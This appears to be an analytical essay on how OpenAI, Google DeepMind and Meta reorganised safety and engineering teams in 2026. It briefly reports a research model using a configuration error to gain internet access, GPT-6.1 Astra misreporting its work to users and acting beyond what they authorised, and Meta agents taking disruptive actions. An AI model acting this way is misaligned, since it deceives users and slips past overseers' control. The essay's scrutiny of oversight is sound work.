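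When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff in safety, security and research. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives staff on duty a recognised power to stop work and makes pausing the default. However, the power applies to work inside the company, which is easier to interrupt than a product launch with a date and an advertising campaign.

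In September, OpenAI again used its power to stop research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

Altman presented the August slowdown as a company decision. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards were good enough to carry on. So OpenAI slowed down while a main competitor did not. One would not expect this of a company that had reorganised purely for speed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows who first proposed the slowdown or whether anyone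 senior opposed it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A clearer case of a stopped launch came on 28 September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before it was due. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so OpenAI was giving up a product that customers would have wanted.

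Jain told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at staying within what the user had authorised, pushing ahead without asking for permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

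In this case, two months after safety moved under research, testers could still examine a model before launch, find faults and report them to somebody with the power to stop the launch, which answers one worry about the reorganisation. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's staff reportedly had nine days to test GPT-4o.

On 18 November OpenAI described its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarises. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI said that it now demanded stronger evidence, that this slowed its releases, and that it had delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they were not yet safe enough. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company had already introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that the model had to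 go through before employees could use it.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers who would have had a new Astra model in October waited one or two months longer. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical dangers and for AI self-improvement. These ratings describe how dangerous the model's abilities could be, not whether OpenAI had corrected the deception and overstepping that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Judging that would require both models' scores on the same alignment tests.

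### Who had the authority to delay?

Outsiders cannot tell from the result whether safety staff had a recognised power to block GPT-6.1 Astra or gave advice that senior executives chose to follow.

The written rules support the second explanation. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The framework also concentrates on dangerous capabilities such as hacking, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it misled users and exceeded its instructions. The stage-by-stage reviews OpenAI described in November may give safety staff a firmer veto, depending on who signs them off and whether anyone can overrule that person.

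The executives also had their own reasons to say no. An agent that lies about what it has done, or acts without permission, is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff got changes made when they could present them as improvements to product quality, which was easy to do with these faults. OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable anyway. It was preparing to sell shares, and politicians were asking about rogue agents, so another embarrassing incident could have done it more harm than a cancelled launch. The decision is still welcome, but safety staff and executives probably wanted much the same thing.

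Jain's authority as head of safety would be easier to judge if Jain wanted to hold back a model against the wishes of Chen or Altman, especially if customers were impatient for it and few of them would ever notice its danger. No such case at OpenAI has become public since July. One could have happened privately, since the company might have no reason to publicise a dispute that Jain won, and people who knew of one that Jain lost would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

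The reporting line may also take longer than two months to have an effect. Heidecke's former staff formed their habits under the old arrangement, and no round of budgets or promotions under Glaese could yet have changed them. The shelving is good evidence that the reorganisation did not immediately disable pre-release review, but weaker evidence of how the same people will behave in 2027.

### David Robinson's criticism

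On 3 October, five days after the shelving, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, and said the company was not careful enough. He had been responsible for transparency in the safety organisation. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

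Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems, and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays these passages from TechCrunch. If Robinson is right, it is reckless to use this method for a system that can break into computers, though it was tolerable for a chatbot that sometimes wrote nonsense.

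Robinson blamed the culture, especially the habit of sprinting from one launch to the next, which left too little room for care. He did not think a new rule or law would be enough. According to the summary in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wanted the kind of rigour found in a nuclear plant. In an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he repeated that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

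A serious argument for iterative deployment is that laboratory tests miss problems that appear when millions of people use a model in ways its makers never imagined. A company that releases in small steps can find these problems while its models are still fairly weak. As Robinson points out, this argument gets weaker as the first failure becomes more harmful. It also doesn't justify any particular speed, since a company can leave several months between small releases.

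GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI caught its faults before release, but a company that habitually rushes can still catch faults in one model. Robinson and Chen agree that launches come quickly. Chen told staff that models were arriving faster and release cycles had become much shorter, and Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years average one every three and a half months. Chen concluded that safety staff should work more closely with researchers, while Robinson concluded that the launches were too close together. Closer integration could make a rushed launch safer, but it would not give anyone more time to work on it.

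Robinson was well placed to see how rushed each launch was, because the safety report has to be ready when the model is, but he was less well placed to see long-term alignment research. Like the people who resigned in 2024, he is a self-selected witness. 爱范儿 quotes online commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held. A large shareholding might explain how Robinson could afford to resign, but it has no bearing on whether the launches were rushed.

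### The October dismissals

The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Early reports suggested that some of the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

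The researchers answered a week later with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

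OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The researchers could have broken a real policy while doing real safety work, and the company could have enforced it to protect confidential information. But a policy on sensitive information is also a convenient way to remove people who are causing trouble, because the company can decline to discuss the evidence by saying it is sensitive.

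According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, the former chief futurist, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he thought that whether such a drastic step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved. Most people would draw opposite conclusions about a leaked training method and a frank email about a security failure. OpenAI has not said publicly which of these the case resembles.

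In their letter, the three dismissed researchers warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. Dent (2026) gives this claim prominence in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Having just lost their jobs, the three are not neutral judges of morale, but the effect they describe could occur even if OpenAI acted in good faith. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an evaluator, but not exactly what they did wrong, will probably share less. The effect would be smaller if OpenAI told its staff precisely what they may share.

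This matters for outside evaluators because they rely on employees to explain what a document means and which other documents exist. METR published its report on the July incident in late August, before the dismissals, so it cannot show whether co-operation later suffered. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which also came before the news broke, shows that researchers were willing to raise concerns in September, when fewer of them had reason to think that doing so might harm their careers.

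The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company. In November OpenAI said that outside parties test its most capable models, and that employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure. Disagreements about whether to disclose an incident go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members also work for OpenAI.

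## Google: responsibility staff moved into DeepMind and out again

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was putting its safety teams under a research executive, Google decided to move a team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, the research laboratory that builds its Gemini models. The team, which tested Google's models for dangers and studied their effects on users, would join global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Google had moved similar staff into DeepMind in 2024, and both times it said the move would strengthen safety.

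| When | Who moved | Where they went | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind | A merged laboratory, Google DeepMind | Faster progress |
| Early 2024 | About 90% of the Responsible Innovation team | Trust and Safety, in global affairs | Clearer accountability |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | Closeness to the models |
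| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 AI responsibility staff | Global affairs | Closeness to other responsibility teams |

The 90% figure is unrelated to the 90 people. The table follows one kind of work rather than one group of people because it is unclear how many of the 90 had come from Google Research in 2024.

### The 2023 merger and the Responsible Innovation team

Until 2023 Google had two leading AI laboratories: DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, and Google Brain, part of the Google Research division. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made Google fear for its search business, and in April 2023 Google merged the two laboratories. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the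 merged laboratory. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, which included Hassabis's message to staff, the laboratory said the changes would help it develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

In February 2021, Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise its work on ethics, according to *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). The merger united two groups of model builders but left at least some of these staff, who studied the models' harms, in Google Research, a different division from the laboratory leading work on Google's most capable models. The merger therefore probably created, or at least widened, the gap that Google said it was closing a year later.

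A separate team, Responsible Innovation, checked Google's projects against the company's AI Principles, its published rules on what it will and won't build. Jen Gennai, who had co-written the principles, founded the team in 2018. Its specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with product and engineering teams, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

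In early 2024 Gennai left the team, and Google moved about 90% of its members to the trust and safety team in global affairs. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the change left employees questioning whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. Most of the jobs apparently survived, but the team lost the person who knew best what the principles meant and whom to call when a product broke them. Ali and colleagues' interviews suggest that such losses matter a good deal. However, Google said it was investing more in AI testing in trust and safety, so the staff who moved may have gained better tools.

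The reviewers' influence also depended on the rules they applied. In February 2025 Google dropped the commitment in its AI Principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. After that, reviewers in any division who objected to a weapons project could no longer point to a written promise against it.

### Into DeepMind, April 2024

Pichai announced the next move in *Building for our AI future*, a memo to all staff about changes meant to "improve velocity and execution". Google was putting all its model-building teams into DeepMind, and the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would go there too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

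In the same passage, Pichai said that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams, almost certainly including most of Responsible Innovation, into the central Trust and Safety team. So in 2024 Google was already moving some responsibility staff closer to the model builders and others into a central department. Pichai said both moves would make accountability clearer and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users". This could be a sensible division of labour, because staff close to the researchers can influence how a model is trained, while a central team can hold every product to the same launch requirements, which Google was standardising at the time.

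The strongest argument for moving the Responsible AI teams into DeepMind was access. All the model building was in DeepMind, so anyone left in Google Research would have had to ask another division for each new model and for information about upcoming ones.

Google had recently paused Gemini's image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, an episode that Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* gives as background to the memo. Reviewers who saw the model earlier might have caught the fault. But it was also an embarrassing product failure, so a product manager would have wanted to fix it anyway. Pichai said Google was expanding its tests partly to make answers "accurate and responsive to our users' prompts". Working closely with engineers is better suited to problems like this than to disputes over whether to launch at all.

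Google also argued that putting teams closer together would speed up launches. Later in 2024 it moved the team behind the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, into DeepMind. According to Google's *The AI opportunity*, this would improve feedback loops and "enable fast deployment of our new models". Reviewers working closer to these teams would learn about each launch sooner, but if the teams shipped more often, the reviewers would have less time for each one. In his memo, Pichai promised more investment in testing but gave no figures for reviewers or launches that would show which effect was larger.

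The move probably made the Responsible AI staff less independent, because they joined a laboratory whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was responsible for building the models they examined. Hassabis had a reputation for taking AI's dangers seriously, which may have protected them, but this protection depended on who ran the laboratory.

DeepMind was also expanding its technical safety research around this time. It formed an AI Safety and Alignment organisation led by Anca Dragan, who also ran a safety laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, the organisation included a new team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, alongside the existing Scalable Alignment group. The 2026 transfer appears to have affected the responsibility staff but not these researchers.

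### What went wrong at DeepMind in 2026

Google reorganised in August 2026 after several bad months. Gemini 3 had led the field in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. In May Google presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counts three missed deadlines in all. Engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritise coding the previous summer, when it was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT.

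*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that Google held back the model because internal tests showed it still lagging behind rivals, notably in coding. The delay shows that Google would postpone an uncompetitive model, but it does not show whether safety staff could have postponed it. They may still have gained extra weeks with the model, if the version they were testing did not keep changing.

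In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Some staff wanted shares in companies about to go public, and others were tired of being behind. An engineer told Nolan that the workload had meant 60-hour weeks for months and that people were burning out. The engineer was describing work on models, not safety testing, but testers need engineers to explain how a model works and fix the problems they find, and engineers working 60-hour weeks have little time to do this.

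Google employees also objected to the company's April deal with the Pentagon, which allowed the military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 of them signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal in June. He had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to win the support of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. At least one member of the safety staff therefore left for a reason other than the rush to catch up.

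On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would focus on long-term strategy and scientific uses of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean's departure was announced the same day, and that he was leaving to found a company with three other senior Google researchers.

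Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* notes that Google did not attribute the change to the delays. But Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". A spokesperson called Hassabis's new role an expanded one, though titles are not much help in judging whether it is. In 2023 Google called Dean's appointment as chief scientist an "elevated role", while people familiar with that reorganisation told reporters that he was leaving management.

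The new reporting line was a smaller change than it appeared. Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, reporting directly to him, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Pichai wanted Google's products to be "evolving just as quickly as our models", according to a memo quoted by Semafor. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California for the job. By August 2026, Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project began in 2023.

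In August, Kavukcuoglu also got the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. While Hassabis was chief executive, a safety researcher worried about a launch could appeal to someone inside DeepMind who ranked above the person running Gemini. Now Kavukcuoglu runs both Gemini and DeepMind, and the next person to appeal to is Pichai. The practical loss may be small, since there is no public record of anyone using the earlier route to stop a launch.

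Accounts differ on how much autonomy DeepMind lost. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Google as concentrating its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting there and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Three of Cai's sources said some of the departing leaders had given their staff unusual freedom to do research not directly related to Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams.

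The same demand to concentrate on Gemini could hurt safety research, especially research on systems that do not exist yet. Safety research also needs scarce chips. Senior managers in Google's cloud business expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips, and Google's cofounder Sergey Brin was pressing for more resources for AI that improves itself. This does not show that Google cut the resources of DeepMind's safety researchers, but OpenAI's Superalignment team had received few chips when several stronger groups wanted them too.

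### The transfer to global affairs

On 6 August, the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of DeepMind staff that several "nontechnical" teams would move into Google's corporate structure. Cai's sources did not name the teams. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported, based on an internal email and message-board discussions, that the AI responsibility team of about 90 people was moving to global affairs.

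"Nontechnical" was an odd description of this team, if it was one of those the two leaders meant. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) says the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In such tests, specialists typically check whether a model gives someone meaningfully more help towards making a weapon than a textbook or search engine would. They may need a version of the model without its usual refusals, which hide what the model can do. They may also need to retest it when developers give it new tools.

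The team also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. This work depends more on seeing how people use the finished product. A chatbot that passes every weapons test might still encourage a lonely user to withdraw from friends.

Members of the team feared that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so might not know which questions to ask. They also worried that their research would become less independent and that they would miss dangers in new models. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Journal's report. These requests are better evidence of concern than complaints on a message board, because asking to change teams is a bigger step than posting. But the staff may also have had ordinary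 motives, since many researchers would rather work in a famous laboratory than in a policy department.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said many teams across the company worked on safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them better inform the safety of its models and products. It did not publicly explain why the team could not do this from inside DeepMind.

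The transfer was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). It probably went ahead, since Google had told the staff, turned down requests for exceptions and defended the decision in public. But no later public source appears to confirm that it did, or that all 90 people moved.

It is also unclear which safety teams stayed. The refused requests show that some research teams were remaining in DeepMind, and Turner's former team was still there in June. The reports don't suggest that Google planned to move the alignment researchers, so they most likely stayed. If so, DeepMind kept the people who study how to make future models safe but lost many of those who check what current models can do. The transfer could make the review of each release less thorough without slowing alignment research.

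### Comparing the two justifications

In 2024 Google argued that moving responsibility staff closer to the engineers would help, and in 2026 it argued the same for moving them closer to one another.

The 2026 argument has some merit. When responsibility work is spread across several divisions, teams may duplicate some tests and miss others. Teams under one management can share methods, agree on what counts as a serious result and help each other at busy times. If Trust and Safety is still in global affairs, where it was in early 2024, the transfer would also bring together two groups of reviewers that Google had placed in different divisions.

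But this does not answer the team's main worry, which was about access. To take an invented example, having more colleagues who understand biological risks would be little help to testers if none of them knew that the next Gemini model could operate laboratory software. Google argued in 2024 that being close to the builders helps with this, and it did not explain in 2026 why that had stopped being true. The chatbot researchers may also end up further from the Gemini app team, which has been in DeepMind since 2024 too.

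A strict review process could make up for some of the distance. In a report published before the transfer, Google (2026) says it evaluates a wide range of risks before each launch and has experts review its AI launches. If the rules entitle the 90 people to early versions of each model and to answers from its developers, they can test the model from any division. If the rules involve them only shortly before launch, they will depend on the engineers' goodwill to get access or answers any earlier.

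The effect on the team's independence is harder to judge, because it depends on whom the team needs to be independent from. In DeepMind, the team reported up to Kavukcuoglu, whose job is to make Gemini competitive quickly. The head of global affairs is not responsible for releasing a model. Judging by that difference alone, the transfer should make it easier for the team to report a result that would delay a launch, and the 2024 move into DeepMind should have made it harder.

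The staff still had good reason to worry, because lobbyists also have an interest in the results. Suppose the team found that long conversations with Gemini made some teenagers more anxious. A product manager might be content to publish this once the problem was fixed, while someone arguing against new rules for chatbots might prefer not to publish it at all. Google says on its public policy site that responsibility means helping to improve people's lives as well as reducing risks. That is a reasonable view, but a team whose managers are judged on both may be pushed to produce more positive research. However, policy staff have to explain the company's failures to governments, so they may care more than engineers about avoiding a scandal. Overall, the transfer probably reduces the pressure to approve models quickly but increases the pressure over what to study and publish.

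Neither move clearly gave the reviewers authority to delay a release. In 2024 Pichai promised clearer accountability "at every level", which is not a veto. After the 2026 transfer, a tester who disagreed with Kavukcuoglu would need the head of global affairs to take up the case, probably with Pichai, who had just told the laboratory to accelerate. This could work for an alarming result on biological weapons, but it seems much less likely to work for a moderate worry about emotional dependence, because a busy senior executive may not want to ask a favour over it.

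No job cuts were reported in the team, so its headcount probably changed little at first. Some people who were refused a place in DeepMind may have left since, and rival laboratories were hiring. As for the time available for testing, Google released three smaller Gemini models while 3.5 Pro was late, and said it had already started training Gemini 4. Combining the responsibility teams would help if it let more people share the testing, but Google did not say how many reviewers the combined group would have or how long they would get with each model.

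Both moves could have been right if circumstances changed between them. In 2024 the tests may have been new enough that their designers needed to work beside the engineers, and by 2026 they may have been routine enough to run from elsewhere. This is more believable for a fixed set of chemistry questions than for research on how people respond to a new kind of chatbot, and Google did not make this argument publicly. A simpler explanation is that both transfers followed from other decisions. In 2024 Google was gathering its model builders in one place, and in 2026 it was moving work out of DeepMind that did not help DeepMind catch up. The safety benefits could still be real, but they were probably not the main reason for either move.

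### Gemini 4

Gemini 4 is the obvious model to examine for effects of the transfer, because it was in training when Google announced the reorganisation and Hassabis named it in his note to staff. The reported fears date from August, before the planned move and the model's release, so they are only predictions about its testing.

Useful evidence would show whether testers received Gemini 4 at the same stage of development as earlier Gemini models, had as long to work on it and ran tests at least as demanding. A model card might list the tests but is unlikely to say when staff got access, and Google has published some Gemini model cards late. Even a clear decline in testing would be hard to blame on the transfer alone, because in the same few months DeepMind changed its leader, lost senior researchers and was trying to speed up. An account from a tester who asked for something after the move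 and did not get it would be more informative, particularly if the same person had been able to get it before.

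## Meta's smaller engineering teams and the incidents of 2026

Meta moved thousands of ordinary engineers in 2026, including some who kept its products secure and running, whereas the people who moved at OpenAI and Google were mostly safety staff. No other large company has tried so openly to rebuild itself around talent density. Meta's major technical and security incidents rose 40% in a year, according to leaked internal figures, and some commentators blamed the smaller teams. They may be partly right, but the timing and the other changes at Meta make this hard to prove.

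### Meta Superintelligence Labs

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became worried that the company's AI work was not producing the breakthroughs it needed. Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. It gathered its AI staff into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, which had four groups. TBD Lab, a small new group, built the most advanced models, and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, did more basic research. The other two worked on AI products and on the computing infrastructure that everyone else relied on.

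In October 2025 Wang cut roughly 600 of the division's several thousand jobs. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* reports that the cuts affected FAIR, products and infrastructure, while TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be "more load-bearing". He expected most of those affected to find other jobs at Meta.

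Arithmetic supports Wang's point about conversations. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so a team of 15 has 105 pairs and a team of four has 6. The larger team doesn't need all 105 conversations, and it will decide faster if it drops most of them. But a reviewer may learn about a risky change through one of those conversations, and an engineer may mention an old failure in another. More also goes wrong when a "load-bearing" person leaves.

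### Pods and Project OT

Meta was already trying small teams elsewhere. In one pilot it set up five "pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer, and asked them for prototypes in four weeks instead of planning products over six months. Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, compared this to the fast break in basketball, which lets a team take more shots, according to Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. By October 2025 Meta was encouraging other teams to do the same through an internal "AI-Native Playbook". Under the playbook, pods of three to five people replaced traditional product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Everyone in a pod had the same title, "builder", and there were fewer layers of middle management. At least 11 units had pods by June 2026.

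The head of a unit would oversee 30 to 50 people. Pod leaders handled the daily work but had no formal authority as managers, according to the technology news site TechSpot. If a manager has 20 hours a week for individual staff, each person gets two and a half hours in a team of eight, but only 24 minutes in a team of 50. An engineer could easily spend 24 minutes just explaining a vague worry about a product. Flat structures also depend on personal influence, as Ali and colleagues noted, and that is hard to build with a boss one rarely sees.

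In January 2026, at a retreat in Hawaii, Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned a much larger reorganisation called Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed the details in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small "talent-dense" groups would supervise the agents. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, through layoffs and transfers. They planned one wave of changes for May and another for November. A human-resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as those of 2022–23, when Meta cut about a quarter of its staff.

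On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave. Paul could not establish why. By then, employees were in open revolt, some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending, and internal data showed that the agents were not raising productivity as much as the plan had assumed.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but disputed its scale. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, the company said that the 60% figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams, that several major units were outside the exercise, and that it never intended to cut 60% of the whole company. Meta said the scenarios also included moving people to other jobs. This account is compatible with Paul's documents. The 60% figure is good evidence of what Meta's leaders were willing to consider, but the changes they made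 were smaller.

### The transfers and layoffs

In March 2026 Maher Saba, a vice president, announced a new unit called Applied AI Engineering and invited volunteers. The next month he began assigning people to it. "The transfers aren't optional", he told an employee, according to *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (Reuters, 9 April 2026). The unit was to build tools and tests that would speed up the development of AI agents. Saba hoped the agents would eventually do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products, while people monitored them. Much of the engineers' work was more basic, such as writing software puzzles for the agents to train on.

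The unit reportedly had up to 50 staff per manager. In June, after complaints, Zuckerberg said Meta would scale back such high ratios, as Paul and Babu report in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mstakes' in AI Workforce Shift*.

On 20 May Meta laid off about 10% of its employees. It was also moving 7,000 people to new AI work, though some had transferred earlier. Together, the layoffs and transfers affected about one in five of the 77,986 people Meta employed at the end of March. The company also closed 6,000 vacancies. Reuters' *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told staff that many parts of the company could now have a flatter structure, with small teams that could "move faster and with more ownership".

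Saba had said that Meta was moving its "strongest talent" into Applied AI. If so, the older teams that looked after Facebook and Instagram lost more than their headcounts suggest, because some of Meta's best engineers were among those who left them.

The number of engineers these teams lost is uncertain. Gergely Orosz, a former engineer who writes a newsletter about the industry, reported in June that Meta had reassigned 30–50% of the engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. In *The Pulse*, he later put the reassignments at 20–30% of engineers in infrastructure and product teams, on top of the 10% layoffs. The higher figure may include the layoffs or describe the worst-hit teams. Even by the lower estimate, a team of 12 would have lost about four people to layoffs and reassignments combined.

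Orosz had spoken to teams that lost key engineers, along with their knowledge of systems that nobody else understood as well. He also thinks a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns to answer alerts, needs at least six people. Each engineer in a rota of six is on call every sixth week, but in a pod of three it is every third week, and if one person is on holiday and another is ill, the third answers every alert. Pods could share a rota, but then the person answering an alert might know little about the system that had failed.

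Zuckerberg presented the transfers as a safer way to experiment than layoffs alone. In a memo quoted in Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made mistakes in AI workforce shift* (2026), he wrote that Meta could shrink teams knowing that it could "transfer some people back" if this proved a mistake. Meta did let some engineers return. This is an advantage over firing them, but it works only for people who are still at the company, and Orosz described a wave of resignations after the layoffs. Returning engineers also can't retroactively review the changes that colleagues made in the meantime.

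### The rise in incidents

Major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40% from the previous year, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%, according to Paul's investigation. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* and The Next Web both relay its figures. The incidents included service disruptions and possible data leaks. Meta declined to comment on its internal data.

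The 70% increase is in the staff time spent on incidents, and some of it reflects there being more incidents. If staff time rose to 1.7 times its previous level and incidents to 1.4 times, each incident took about 21% more staff time on average. The incidents may have been worse, or the people who knew how to fix them may have moved to Applied AI. The figures don't show how long users had to wait, so the response may not have been slower. Meta may have put more people on each incident and ended it sooner.

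Meta was also changing its software much more often. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff in June that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. Dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in each kind of change gives a rough estimate of how the number of incidents per change has shifted.

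| Kind of change | Growth in a year | Incidents per change |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms | 220% | Down 56% |
| Changes that reached users | 36% | Up 3% |

By this calculation, Meta had far fewer incidents per code change than a year earlier, and about the same number per new feature. One might expect this if the company was simply making more changes and some of them broke things. The comparison is crude, because incidents can come from systems that Bosworth's figures leave out, and AI agents may split one piece of work into many small changes. It is also little comfort to users whose messages leak, since the leak harms them however many successful code changes Meta made that week.

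AI-written code is therefore the main rival explanation. Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of 2026 (daily.dev, 2026), and had begun to consider their use of AI in performance evaluations. In April an internal post warned that unchecked agents were carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". An agent can delete the wrong data whether its supervisors work in a team of 4 or 15, although the larger team is more likely to have someone free to check it.

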